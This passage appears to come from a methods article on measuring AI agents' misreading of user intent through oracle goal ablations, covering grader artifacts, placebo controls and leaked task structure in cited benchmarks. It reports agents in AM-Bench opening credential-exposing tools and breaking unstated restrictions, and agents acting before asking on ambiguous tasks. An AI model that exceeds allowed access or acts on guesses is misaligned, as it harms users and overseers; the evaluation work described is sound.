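Agent tasks are very different from multiple-choice questions, and there is less evidence about them. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for the separate stages of a simulated cyberattack, tried one paraphrase of each prompt on three models. Some individual scores changed, but the main conclusions did not. In the object-search test, average success varied by only 2.8 points across four styles of request.

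Earlier studies found much larger effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes one by Sclar and colleagues where accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. In another, by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. These are extremes, and an evaluator who writes two sensible prompts is unlikely to see a difference nearly as large.

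### Sensitivity that comes from the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid grading. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common grading method uses the probability a model assigns to each answer option. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. On mathematics problems, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the language-model judge.

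A rigid grader can distort the oracle gap because the goal statement may change the form of the answer. An agent might write "4200" when the user asks for a total and "$4,200.00" when the oracle goal mentions total earnings in dollars. If the grader accepts only one of these, part of the gap reflects formatting. Graders that check the outcome, such as whether a reservation exists, mostly avoid this problem.

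A language model is a more flexible grader, but its verdicts can depend on how the grading prompt is written. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models two equivalent sets of grading instructions and had them choose the better of two answers. One model made the same choice under both sets on 8 of 10 questions and the other on 7 of 10, though ten questions is a tiny sample. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that the format of the grading prompt shifted tool-call scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of grader and agent but had a different effect for another. Evaluators should therefore use the same grading prompt in every condition and read a sample of the rejected answers from each.

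### Several wordings of each prompt

Evaluators can write several versions of both the request and the goal statement. If the gap is about the same for every combination, it can't be due to one unusually good or bad wording.

The paraphrases of a request have to be equally ambiguous. Rewriting "Could you pass that from the sofa?" as "Could you hand me the book on the sofa?" gives away the goal. Romanou and colleagues count a paraphrase as faithful if the right answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. For ambiguous requests, evaluators also need to check that the paraphrase adds no information, for example by asking people to guess the goal from each version.

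Using more tasks does not solve the problem if every goal statement follows the same template, such as "The user wants...". The template may raise or lower success on all the tasks together, so its effect doesn't average out. Let τ be the standard deviation of the average success rate across templates, and suppose it is the same in both conditions. With K templates per condition, the choice of templates alone gives the gap a standard error of

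τ√(2/K)

If τ is 2 points, this standard error is 2.8 points with one template per condition and 1.4 with four. A 5-point gap from a single pair of templates would then be weak evidence of misread intent, even with thousands of tasks. To include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, an evaluator squares both standard errors, adds the squares and takes the square root.

By this standard, the object-search result looks solid. The gap was at least 16.8 points for every style of request, several times the spread among the styles. However, the oracle condition used only one wording, the bare category name, so nobody knows how much the success rate would have changed with a wording such as "The person wants the microwave".

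### Added text that does not contain the goal

A goal statement makes the prompt longer, and the extra text might affect the agent whatever its content. To test this, an evaluator can replace the goal statement with a sentence of the same length that reveals nothing about the goal. For the robot, the sentence might be "The person has lived in this apartment for several years." If it raises success as much as the goal statement does, the agent didn't need the goal.

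The placebo could also lower success. In the *Brittlebench* tests, adding text without changing the questions lowered GPT-5's score by up to 4.8 points. If a goal statement has a similar effect, the ordinary oracle gap understates the value of knowing the goal. When the goal replaces a longer request, as in the object-search test, the evaluator should add the neutral text to the oracle prompt instead.

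Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, used a similar control for conversations. In their benchmark, a simulated user revises and withdraws parts of a request, and the agent has to satisfy the final version. Qwen3.5-122B scored 77.8 out of 100 on average when it got the final request in a single message, and 46.9 when the request changed during a conversation. The control conversations had the same number of turns, but the user gave the final request at the start and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed. The score was 73.4, so the extra turns explain only about 4 of the 31 points lost.

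On the 21 mathematics problems, though, the control accounted for the whole loss. The model solved 20 when given a single message, but 14 both in the control and when the request changed. A placebo can therefore have little effect on average and still account for the entire loss on one type of task.

A goal statement might also help because it alerts the agent that the request needs careful thought. An evaluator can test this with a second placebo, such as "The person has a particular object in mind." *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with instructions that users give bit by bit. In the 2026 version (Laban and colleagues), a warning that the user's instructions might be incomplete and spread over several messages improved performance by only about 1%. This suggests that a warning without the missing information does little,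 at least for the models in that study.

### Stating the goal when it is already clear

Another control is to state the goal even when the request is unambiguous, where the expected gap is zero. Stating the goal lowered success on such requests at Level 1 of HandMeThat.

Zhang and colleagues provide a rough version of this control with 100 tasks in which an agent uses simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. The agent scored 69.7 when the user's goal was clear and never changed, and 76.4 when it received the true final goal from the oracle. The share of tasks with full marks rose from 19% to 31%. If the agent already had all the information in the first condition, the improvement must have come from something other than new information, perhaps repetition or the position of the goal. Zhang and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, and the 12-point rise in the share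 of tasks with full marks is only about two standard errors if the runs are independent.

The neutral sentence and the clear requests can be combined in one experiment. These are hypothetical success rates, in per cent.

| What the agent receives | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 59 | 78 |
| Request and neutral sentence | 57 | 77 |
| Request and stated goal | 80 | 81 |

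The ordinary oracle gap is 21 points. Stating the goal instead of the neutral sentence adds 23 points on ambiguous requests and 4 on clear ones. The 4 points can't come from resolving ambiguity, so the best estimate of the success lost to misread intent is 23 − 4 = 19 points.

This subtraction assumes that the side effects are the same on both kinds of request. They may not be if the clear requests come from easier tasks. A ceiling effect could also hide the side effects if the agent already completes nearly all the clear requests. Like comparing two agents' gaps, the subtraction requires more tasks than measuring a single gap.

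### The same information in a different arrangement

The oracle condition often presents information more neatly than the user did. An evaluator can test whether the form matters by keeping all the information and changing only its arrangement. Laban and colleagues did this by splitting about 600 instructions into short pieces. For example, one maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and later pieces supply the numbers.

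Laban and colleagues gave each model the instructions in three forms: the original instruction, all its pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and at most one piece per turn from a simulated user. The bulleted list keeps the wording of the pieces but removes the conversation. They tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. The six task types were code, database queries, tool calls, mathematics, table captions, and summaries.

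Scores with the bulleted list averaged about 95% of those with the original instruction. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by 39%. Rewording and rearrangement therefore explain only about an eighth of the average loss. Individual results can differ greatly from these averages, as these scores for two models show.

| Model and task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
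|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, database | 91.1 | 87.9 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 91.7 | 91.8 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

Llama scored about 20 points lower on code when it received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when it received the original instruction. It lost 19 of those points even when the pieces came as a bulleted list in one message. Without the bulleted-list test, an evaluator would have attributed all 20 to the conversation. On database queries, the same model lost 56 points in the conversation but only 3 with the bulleted list.

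The remaining loss mixes misread intent with other problems. The model has all the information by the end of the conversation, but Laban and colleagues found that models often guess the missing details early, propose a complete solution too soon and then rely on it too heavily. The early guess is a misreading, but sticking to it after the user has supplied the facts is a different problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to misread intent, and reduces it with a second model that rewrites what the user said as explicit instructions. But the rewriting also arranges the information better, so the result doesn't show whether the clearer intent or the better arrangement helped.

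In a further test on four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues had the user restate every piece at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message. An evaluator would therefore find a gap of about 18 points by adding the goal to the conversation, but about 32 by replacing the conversation with the goal. The final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and let it try again, which may account for some of the 18 points.

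### Results on newer models

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between original instructions and gradual conversations on five models. The loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, both from 2026, and 19.3 to 22.4 for three older models. The problem therefore persists in newer models, though it may be getting smaller. The study did not include a bulleted-list condition, so the arrangement of the information could explain part of the loss.

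Li and colleagues also replayed the conversations with the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On 264 conversations, this raised the final score by 6.9 points. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the gain was 6.8 points. The content of the earlier replies had therefore lowered the score, while their length had almost no effect.

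Two other studies kept the control that puts all the pieces in one message. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which used question-answering tasks, the largest model in each family kept 94.3% of its original score in this condition, close to the earlier average. The results for speech models in *SCB* (2026) were less clear-cut. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the original instruction, 81.6% with the pieces in one message and 76.6% with the pieces over several turns. The conversation seems to raise the score by 6.6 points compared with the original instruction, but it lowers the score by 5 points compared with the same pieces in one message. The second comparison is better evidence about the effect of conversation because the wording is more closely matched.

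### When the gap holds up

A gap is good evidence of misread intent if it is clearly larger than the spread among paraphrases, disappears on unambiguous tasks and grows as requests become more ambiguous. Side effects of the goal statement can't easily explain that growth, because they should be about the same however ambiguous the request is.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models for this kind of growth by increasing the number of revised and withdrawn details in each conversation. They compared the share of tasks that earned full marks after the conversation with the share when the model got the final request directly. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference grew from 24.8 points at the easiest level to 35.2 at the middle level and 40.8 at the hardest. The difference grew at each step for seven of the eight models, while for DeepSeek V4 Pro it dipped slightly at the middle level and then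 rose sharply.

More revisions also make a conversation longer. In a larger set of tasks, the average length rose from 13 turns at the easiest level to 37 at the hardest. Some of the growth could therefore come from length, although the control with neutral confirmations suggests that length adds little, at least for Qwen3.5-122B. Evaluators who vary the ambiguity of single requests can avoid this problem by keeping every version the same length.

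Even a gap that meets all three conditions describes only the average. When Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Average accuracy barely changed between templates because the questions that went from wrong to right offset those that went from right to wrong. The object-search requests may be another example, since few succeeded in all four styles even though the averages were close.

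An agent may fail a task when given the request and pass it when given the stated goal just because the wording is different. Repeating both prompts many times doesn't rule this out, since every run uses the same two wordings. To conclude that the agent misread a particular request, the evaluator needs repeated runs with several wordings of both the request and the goal.

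## When the stated goal gives away how to do the task

Testing several paraphrases of a goal statement won't reveal whether it gives extra help, because every faithful paraphrase would repeat that help. For example, the oracle might tell the robot, "The person wants the book under the blue cushion on the sofa." This tells the robot where to look as well as what the person wants. If the robot had already understood the request but would not have lifted the cushion, the statement turns a failure into a success without correcting any misunderstanding.

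Leaked task structure is information about how to do the task that enters with the stated goal. It can take several forms:

- The steps or their order, as in "Move the cushion, then hand her the book."
- The location of an object or file, as in "the book under the cushion".
- Which candidates to ignore, as in "She doesn't want the coat or the magazine." FISER's filter for irrelevant objects gives its planner this kind of help.
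- The number of items, as in "She wants all three books", which tells a robot that has found two to keep looking.
- The grader's criteria, as in "The robot has to hold the book within 30 centimetres of her hand."

### From an end state to a plan

ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, has both goals and detailed instructions for reaching them. *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of its goals, "Put a clean sponge on a metal rack", along with instructions such as "Go to the left and face the faucet side of the bathtub". An evaluator with both texts could easily write an oracle statement that is more detailed than the goal but less detailed than the instructions. The table shows how this might happen, both for this task and for a made-up coding task in which a user complains that "the dates on my invoices are wrong".

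| What the statement contains | Household task | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| End state | A clean sponge is on the metal rack. | Invoices show the date in the customer's time zone. |
| Pass criteria | A sponge that has been under running water is on the metal rack. | An invoice issued at 23:30 in London shows the next day's date for a customer in Tokyo. |
| Location | The sponge from beside the bathtub is clean and on the metal rack. | The date function in the billing module uses the customer's time zone. |
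| Steps | Pick up the sponge beside the bathtub, rinse it under the tap and put it on the metal rack. | In the billing module, look up the customer's time zone, convert the invoice time, then format the date. |

Each row leaves the agent less to work out than the one before, even though all of the statements are true and an evaluator could defend any of them as a clearer version of the goal. The pass criteria are the easiest leak to miss. The Tokyo example reads like a helpful clarification, but the agent can also run it as a test case to check its work.

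*ORACLE-SWE* (2026) compared several kinds of help for coding agents. A reproduction test, which fails while the bug is present and passes once the agent has fixed it, helped most on all three benchmarks. The place to edit helped less, and regression tests, which check that the rest of the program still works, helped least. The paper attributes the reproduction test's value to the precise requirements it defines, but warns that agents may pass the test without solving the underlying problem. If an oracle includes such a test, the evaluator can't tell how much of the gain comes from a clearer goal and how much from having a way to check the answer.

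### Why a leak looks like misread intent

A leak makes execution easier, so some execution failures are counted in the oracle gap. When a leak raised the hypothetical agent's success rate with the goal from 80% to 90%, the gap grew from 21 points to 31, and the residual failure rate fell from 20% to 10%. Misreading and poor execution actually cause about the same number of the agent's failures, but its developer would conclude that misreading causes three times as many.

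The error can be especially large on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and must get every step right to complete a task. It completes 77% of 5-step tasks and 36% of 20-step tasks. If a leak raises its accuracy per step to 98%, those rates rise to 90% and 67%. The same improvement per step adds 13 points to the gap on the short tasks and 31 on the long ones.

### Hints for an agent that already knows the goal

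In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) tested how much various kinds of help improve an agent's performance in three text games. Every prompt stated the goal, so the agent had no intent to infer. In ListWorld, the agent removes elements from a list, working from left to right, until the list matches a target. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for the node with a given value. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to a given square while trying to avoid holes.

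They then switched three oracles on and off. The planning oracle gives the next step, such as "you should first reach (3, 4)" in GridWorld. The state-tracking oracle summarises the current situation, such as the agent's position. History pruning deletes earlier moves and rewrites the task as if it started from the current state. Without those moves, the agent can't work out its own position, so pruning requires the state summary, which leaves six configurations.

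The main tests used four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. These are the success rates of the smallest and largest models, as percentages averaged over all task lengths.

| Help given | ListWorld, 4B | ListWorld, 32B | TreeWorld, 4B | TreeWorld, 32B | GridWorld, 4B | GridWorld, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 17 | 24 | 49 | 38 | 73 |
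| Plan | 12 | 19 | 34 | 65 | 75 | 96 |
| State | 18 | 30 | 29 | 93 | 43 | 88 |
| State and plan | 21 | 33 | 37 | 97 | 86 | 98 |
| State and pruning | 29 | 53 | 54 | 66 | 43 | 76 |
| State, plan and pruning | 30 | 64 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 81 |

In GridWorld, planning hints raised the smallest model's success rate from 38% to 75%. The model had its destination in both cases, so none of the 37-point gain came from correcting misread intent. If an evaluator included equally useful hints in a goal statement, the ablation would show a large oracle gap even if the agent had not misread the goal.

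The hints contained no new facts, because Rakhsha and colleagues computed them from information the agent already had. A leak can therefore raise the success rate just by saving the agent some work, and evaluators can't rule out a leak by checking that the agent could have found the same information itself.

The gain depended on the game and the model. In ListWorld, planning hints alone added at most 3 points for any Qwen3 model. In TreeWorld, the state summary added 44 points for the largest model and 5 for the smallest. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a leak on one benchmark by subtracting the gain measured on another.

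Pruning had the most uneven effect. Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks so that all sizes started from similar success rates. In that comparison, pruning helped the 4B and 8B models and hurt the 14B and 32B models. The pattern is clear in TreeWorld, where pruning raised the smallest model from 29% to 54% and lowered the largest from 93% to 66%. Model size explains only part of this difference, because in ListWorld pruning helped every size of Qwen3 and all three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 that they tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a larger model, lost 17 points from pruning in ListWorld when it had only the state summary, but gained 14 when it also had the plan.

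An oracle goal ablation that replaces a long conversation with a one-sentence goal clarifies the goal but also shortens the agent's context. The shorter context could itself raise or lower the agent's success rate.

Hints can also hurt performance. Planning hints on their own lowered GPT-4o's success in ListWorld from 68% to 28%. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the agent following the inserted text accurately. They also found that models did worse when the worked examples in the prompt were formatted differently from the information the models received during the task. So when a hint adds little, the agent may not have needed it or may have failed to use it.

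These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a typical leak. The agent received a new hint at every step, whereas an agent usually reads a goal statement only once. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran without their extended reasoning modes, so current agents may need less help with games this simple.

### A complete plan in customer service

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a complete plan in simulated technical support. A customer, played by another language model, reports a problem, such as mobile data that doesn't work. Some of the fixes are on the customer's phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through them. On 114 telecom tasks with four runs each, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of runs and o4-mini in 42%.

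In one variant, called Oracle Plan, the agent received the sequence of tool calls that would solve the problem, including those the customer had to make. It still had to get the customer to make their calls. The plan raised the success rates of both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and o4-mini gained more. A second variant, No-User, had no customer. The agent received a ticket describing the problem and the success criteria, and it operated every tool itself, including the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher than in the normal setting, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher.

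Correcting misread intent probably accounts for little of either improvement. A customer who reports that mobile data doesn't work obviously wants it to work. The agent lacks the diagnosis, for example that the phone is in airplane mode, and the plan supplies it.

Barres and colleagues attribute the gain without a customer to the difficulty of communication and coordination. This probably explains most of the gain, but the ticket's success criteria and the absence of the simulated customer's mistakes may also have contributed. Those mistakes made success impossible in 3 of the 50 telecom conversations that reviewers checked.

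They also tried a more detailed policy document that described the workflow for each type of problem. The document slightly improved success in the normal and No-User settings but lowered it when the agent already had the plan. They suspect the two sets of directions confused the agent. A goal statement that leaks some of the steps could also interfere with instructions the agent already has.

The scores are out of date. The best models now score about 99% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, which leaves almost no room for a plan to improve the results. But the benchmark's task format is still a useful guide to writing goals. It stores each fault with the calls that fix it, such as turning off airplane mode, and the checks that confirm success, such as whether the phone has service. An evaluator should write the goal from the checks, because a goal like "The customer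 wants airplane mode turned off" gives the agent the solution.

### Measuring the leak

One way to measure a leak is to test a series of increasingly detailed goal statements, from the end state alone to a full plan. Another is to give the agent the task structure without the goal. For the robot, this could be a list of where everything in the room is, without saying which object the person wants. The original request stays in the prompt in every test. The success rates here are hypothetical and are for the same agent as before.

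| What the agent receives | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Request only | 59 |
| Request and list of locations | 66 |
| Request and end state | 80 |
| Request, end state and location | 90 |
| Request and full plan | 95 |

Stating the end state adds 21 points. An evaluator whose only goal statement included the location would report a gap of 31 points. The exact wording would matter much less if the more detailed statements had added almost nothing to the 80%. The ladder can't rule out that the end state itself gives away how to do the task, so the evaluator still has to check for that.

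How much each addition helps also depends on what the agent already has. In TreeWorld, planning hints alone added 16 points for the 8B model and the state summary alone added 5, but together they added 31. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat the difference between two neighbouring statements as the fixed value of a location or a plan.

The list of locations makes the comparison fairer when the goal statement has to mention a location. With the location available in both conditions, the gap is 90 − 66 = 24 points, much closer to 21 than the original 31. It is still slightly larger because an agent that is better at finding things loses more successes when it misreads a request. The comparison also assumes that the agent can use a long list as easily as a single location, which may not be true of a weak model. The method works well for locations and file formats but poorly for steps, since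 "pick up the book and hand it to her" reveals the goal.

Evaluators can check a goal statement for leaks before running the agent. In a blind audit, readers who have never seen the task get only the goal statement. They write down the steps, locations, number of items and success criteria they would expect, and the evaluator compares their guesses with a reference solution. Readers will get some details right through common sense, such as that a dirty sponge needs washing before it goes on the rack. A second group should therefore do the same with only the bare end state. If the first group gets noticeably more right, the longer statement contains a leak. A correct guess about an arbitrary detail, such as the sponge being beside the bathtub, is a strong sign of a leak even if only one reader makes it.

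To test whether the agent used the leaked information, which an audit can't show, evaluators can compare its actions over several runs in each condition, on tasks where the record shows that it understood the request without help. If the oracle added only the goal, the runs should look similar across conditions. If the agent searches the kitchen when given the request but walks straight to the bathtub when given the goal statement, it probably learned the location from the statement. Evaluators can measure, for example, how many places it searches before it finds the object and how closely its first few actions match the reference solution.

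A shorter run is weaker evidence, since an agent that is sure of the goal may skip some checks. An agent may also be following a leaked plan if it repeatedly attempts steps that make no sense in the room it can see. For example, Pchelintsev and colleagues describe a plan for heating a slice of pizza that includes opening the microwave, a step that fails if the door is already open.

### When the method is part of the goal

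You can't always remove the structure, because the user may care how the agent does the task. A developer may want a bug fixed without any change to the functions that other programs use. Sometimes the end state implies an order. One of the robot tasks in *LERa* is "Build two towers in bowls: blue on red, yellow on green". This describes only the result, but the red block clearly has to go in before the blue one.

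A reasonable test is whether the user would object if the agent reached the same result in another way. If so, the method belongs in the goal statement and the grader should check it. Otherwise, including the method is a leak. The same words can be part of the goal in one task and a leak in another. "Three books" is part of the goal if the user wants exactly three, but if she wants all the books and there happen to be three, the agent can use the number to decide when to stop looking. Likewise, "the knife in the sink" in HandMeThat is a necessary description if the user wants that particular knife and a leak if any knife would do.

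A method that passes this test may still make the task easier without making the gap wrong. An agent that had correctly inferred what the developer wanted would also have known to leave those functions alone, so it would have had the same advantage. The gap is meant to include everything the agent loses by failing to understand the user, but not the benefit of help that even a perfect understanding would not have provided, such as the name of the file that contains the bug.

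Reproduction tests are a harder case because they contain information about both the goal and the method. *ORACLE-SWE* found that tests written by agents without access to the true test were also the most valuable form of help, which suggests that capable agents can often infer the criteria. The behaviour a test requires can therefore be part of the user's goal, but a ready-made test also saves the agent the work of writing one. An evaluator can separate the two by describing the required behaviour in a sentence and leaving the test file out of the prompt. If people disagree about whether a method is part of what the user wants, the evaluator can run the oracle condition with and without it and report both gaps.

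## Results for coding and tool-using agents

Tests of coding and office agents usually start from a task that already has a full written description. The evaluator keeps that description for the oracle condition and deletes or blurs part of it for the inferred-goal condition, so the task's existing tests can grade both. But as with LHAW, the deleted part is often impossible to infer, so the score gap between conditions reflects missing information as well as misreading.

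### Six ways to leave something out

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks of command-line and office work. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. The full version of each task states the goal, the context (such as which files and tools to use) and the constraints (such as which records are off limits). Six other versions each make one of these three ambiguous or leave it out. The grader applies the full version's requirements to all seven, including restrictions and output files that the agent may not have been told about.

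Five models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) each ran in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), giving 20 combinations. With three runs of each version, there were 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. The grader recorded whether the agent finished the task (completion) and whether it kept to the constraints (compliance). A run succeeded only if the agent did both. The results below are percentages of runs.

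| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

An ambiguous goal lowered success by about 52 points, and a missing goal lowered it by 64. Each of the six changes lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so the average drops aren't due to a few unusual tasks.

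Misreading may explain little of this, as one of the tasks shows. The full request asks for the number of lines in a text file. The ambiguous version is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the version with the goal missing gives only the file's location and some restrictions. In all three, the grader accepts only the line count. An agent that responds to the ambiguous request with a paragraph about the file's contents has read it sensibly and still fails. An agent given the version without the goal has no way to know that it should count anything.

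Agents failed more often when the context was ambiguous, and they also used more tokens, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 with the full request, probably because they had to compare possible sources. The five-minute limit ended 9.5% of the runs with ambiguous context and 3.9% of the runs with the full request. Excluding the runs that timed out still leaves a performance gap of 48 points, so the time limit is not the main cause.

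The full requests also leak task structure. In a task to prepare a sales report, the full request names the tool that reads the right data, lists the steps and includes a sample submission with regional totals filled in. If those are the real totals, an agent could copy them. The version with ambiguous context leaves out the sample. The grader also checks for certain steps, so a list of steps helps an agent's score more than it would help a user who cares only about the report. In one run on access logs, GPT-5.6 Sol's report passed the output checks, but the run failed because the agent had skipped a required call and used a preview tool.

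### Why unstated restrictions led to zero success

Agents finished slightly more tasks when the constraints were missing than with the full request, but none of the runs without constraints succeeded, because every completed run broke a restriction. The few runs that complied left the task unfinished.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to find times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full request forbids it to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool that opens the packets carries a warning that they expose credentials and are not needed. The version with missing constraints removes both the prohibition and the warning, and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction therefore fails the compliance check. Understanding the user better would not have helped, because the request omits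 the restriction and encourages the agent to break it.

All 20 combinations of model and harness scored zero on this version, so the score can't distinguish careful agents from careless ones. The result shows that agents used restricted tools when nobody told them not to. That matters for safety, but it is not evidence that they misread anything.

The version with ambiguous constraints is closer to a test of understanding. In the meeting task, it still bans clearly secret material but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the final submission, so opening the packet looks like part of the job. The 43-point drop in success therefore reflects both vague wording and a misleading tool description.

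The choice of grader also greatly affects the gaps for constraints. If the grader had checked only completion, the gap would have been 5 points for ambiguous constraints and slightly below zero for missing ones. For goals and context, completion and success give almost the same gap.

### Questions that nobody answered

Almost a third of the runs with a missing goal contained a question. Some agents stopped to ask for the missing information, which is often the right thing to do, but Huang and colleagues did not reply. Those runs usually ended unfinished and counted as failures, just like runs in which the agent guessed wrong.

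To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task. The estimated success of a run is

(1 − C)J + CF

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it did not, and F is the success rate in the three matching full runs. A model labelled the runs that contained questions, and the researchers audited the labels. These are the estimates, in per cent.

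| Version | Runs with a question | Success as scored | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Including answers to the agents' questions raises the estimate for missing goals by 24 points. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of the missing-goal runs, and 95.2% of the runs with a question failed. The matching full runs for those failures succeeded 80.3% of the time, so the increase is 0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803, or about 0.24. Agents ask more questions when a request has no goal, so missing goals look slightly better than ambiguous ones with answers included, although they look worse as scored.

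The estimate assumes that one question recovers everything in the full request, including facts the agent did not ask about. It also assumes that the agent performs as if it had known everything from the start, although models often do worse when they receive the same information over several turns. And if the agent opened a forbidden file before it asked, the substitution erases the violation. All three problems make the estimate too high. However, an agent that expected answers might ask more often.

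*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts a clarifying question as the correct response to 45 ambiguous tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but Alice has sent two with that subject. If the agent changes or sends anything before it asks, the run is a violation. Across 11 models, 38.8% of runs on these tasks were violations, even though the instructions told the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. A weakness of this rule is that an agent also passes if it does nothing and asks nothing.

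Among the runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness with a missing goal, Huang and colleagues found 112 that broke no rules but left the task unfinished. The agent asked a question in 55 of these runs and stopped without asking in the other 57.

The gap can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the agent. Counting every question in the runs with a missing goal as a success would have raised their success rate to about 43% and narrowed the gap from 64 points to 34. An evaluator who can't supply answers should therefore report questions as a separate outcome.

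### Software issues with and without answers

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, gave agents actual answers. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with tests that check the repair. There were three settings:

- In the full setting, the agent received the original issue along with the developers' discussion of it.
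- In the hidden setting, it received only a short summary by GPT-4o.
- In the interactive setting, it received the summary and had to question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who knew the whole issue.

Every model did better with answers to its questions than with the summary alone, but still significantly worse than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of their full-issue performance by asking questions, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

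Haiku resolved 26.8% of issues in the interactive setting, which was 74% more than in the hidden setting and about 80% of its performance with the full issue. Its success rates were therefore roughly 15% with the summary, 27% with answers to its questions and 33% with the full issue. Asking questions closed a little over 60% of the gap of about 18 points between the summary and the full issue. This share is lower than 80% because agents resolve some issues from the summary alone.

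These results also provide a rough check on the estimate in AM-Bench. Haiku had to ask questions on every issue, so substituting its full-setting results would have predicted a success rate of about 33%, but it reached 27% with actual answers. Newer models may use answers better, but the comparison supports the suspicion that the estimate is too high.

Misreading can explain little of the 18-point gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues deliberately made most of the goals unrecoverable by instructing GPT-4o to write summaries too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue. Some goals were still recoverable. For example, Qwen 3 Coder, a newer model they added later, correctly repaired a program's handling of two-digit years without being told what was wrong with it. It reasoned from its knowledge of internet standards, although it may also have seen the published repair in training.

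Both the full and the interactive setting gave the agent more than the user's goal. The developers' discussion may contain ideas for the repair. The simulated user also knew which files needed changes, which the full issue does not always reveal, so its answers could leak task structure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues where it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. The two groups contain different issues, so the locations may not account for the whole difference.

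Agents rarely asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. In a separate test, the agent received either a full issue or a summary and chose whether to ask. The right choice was to ask only about the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 89% of the time with the strongest encouragement and 74% with a neutral prompt. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts.

### Which missing facts matter

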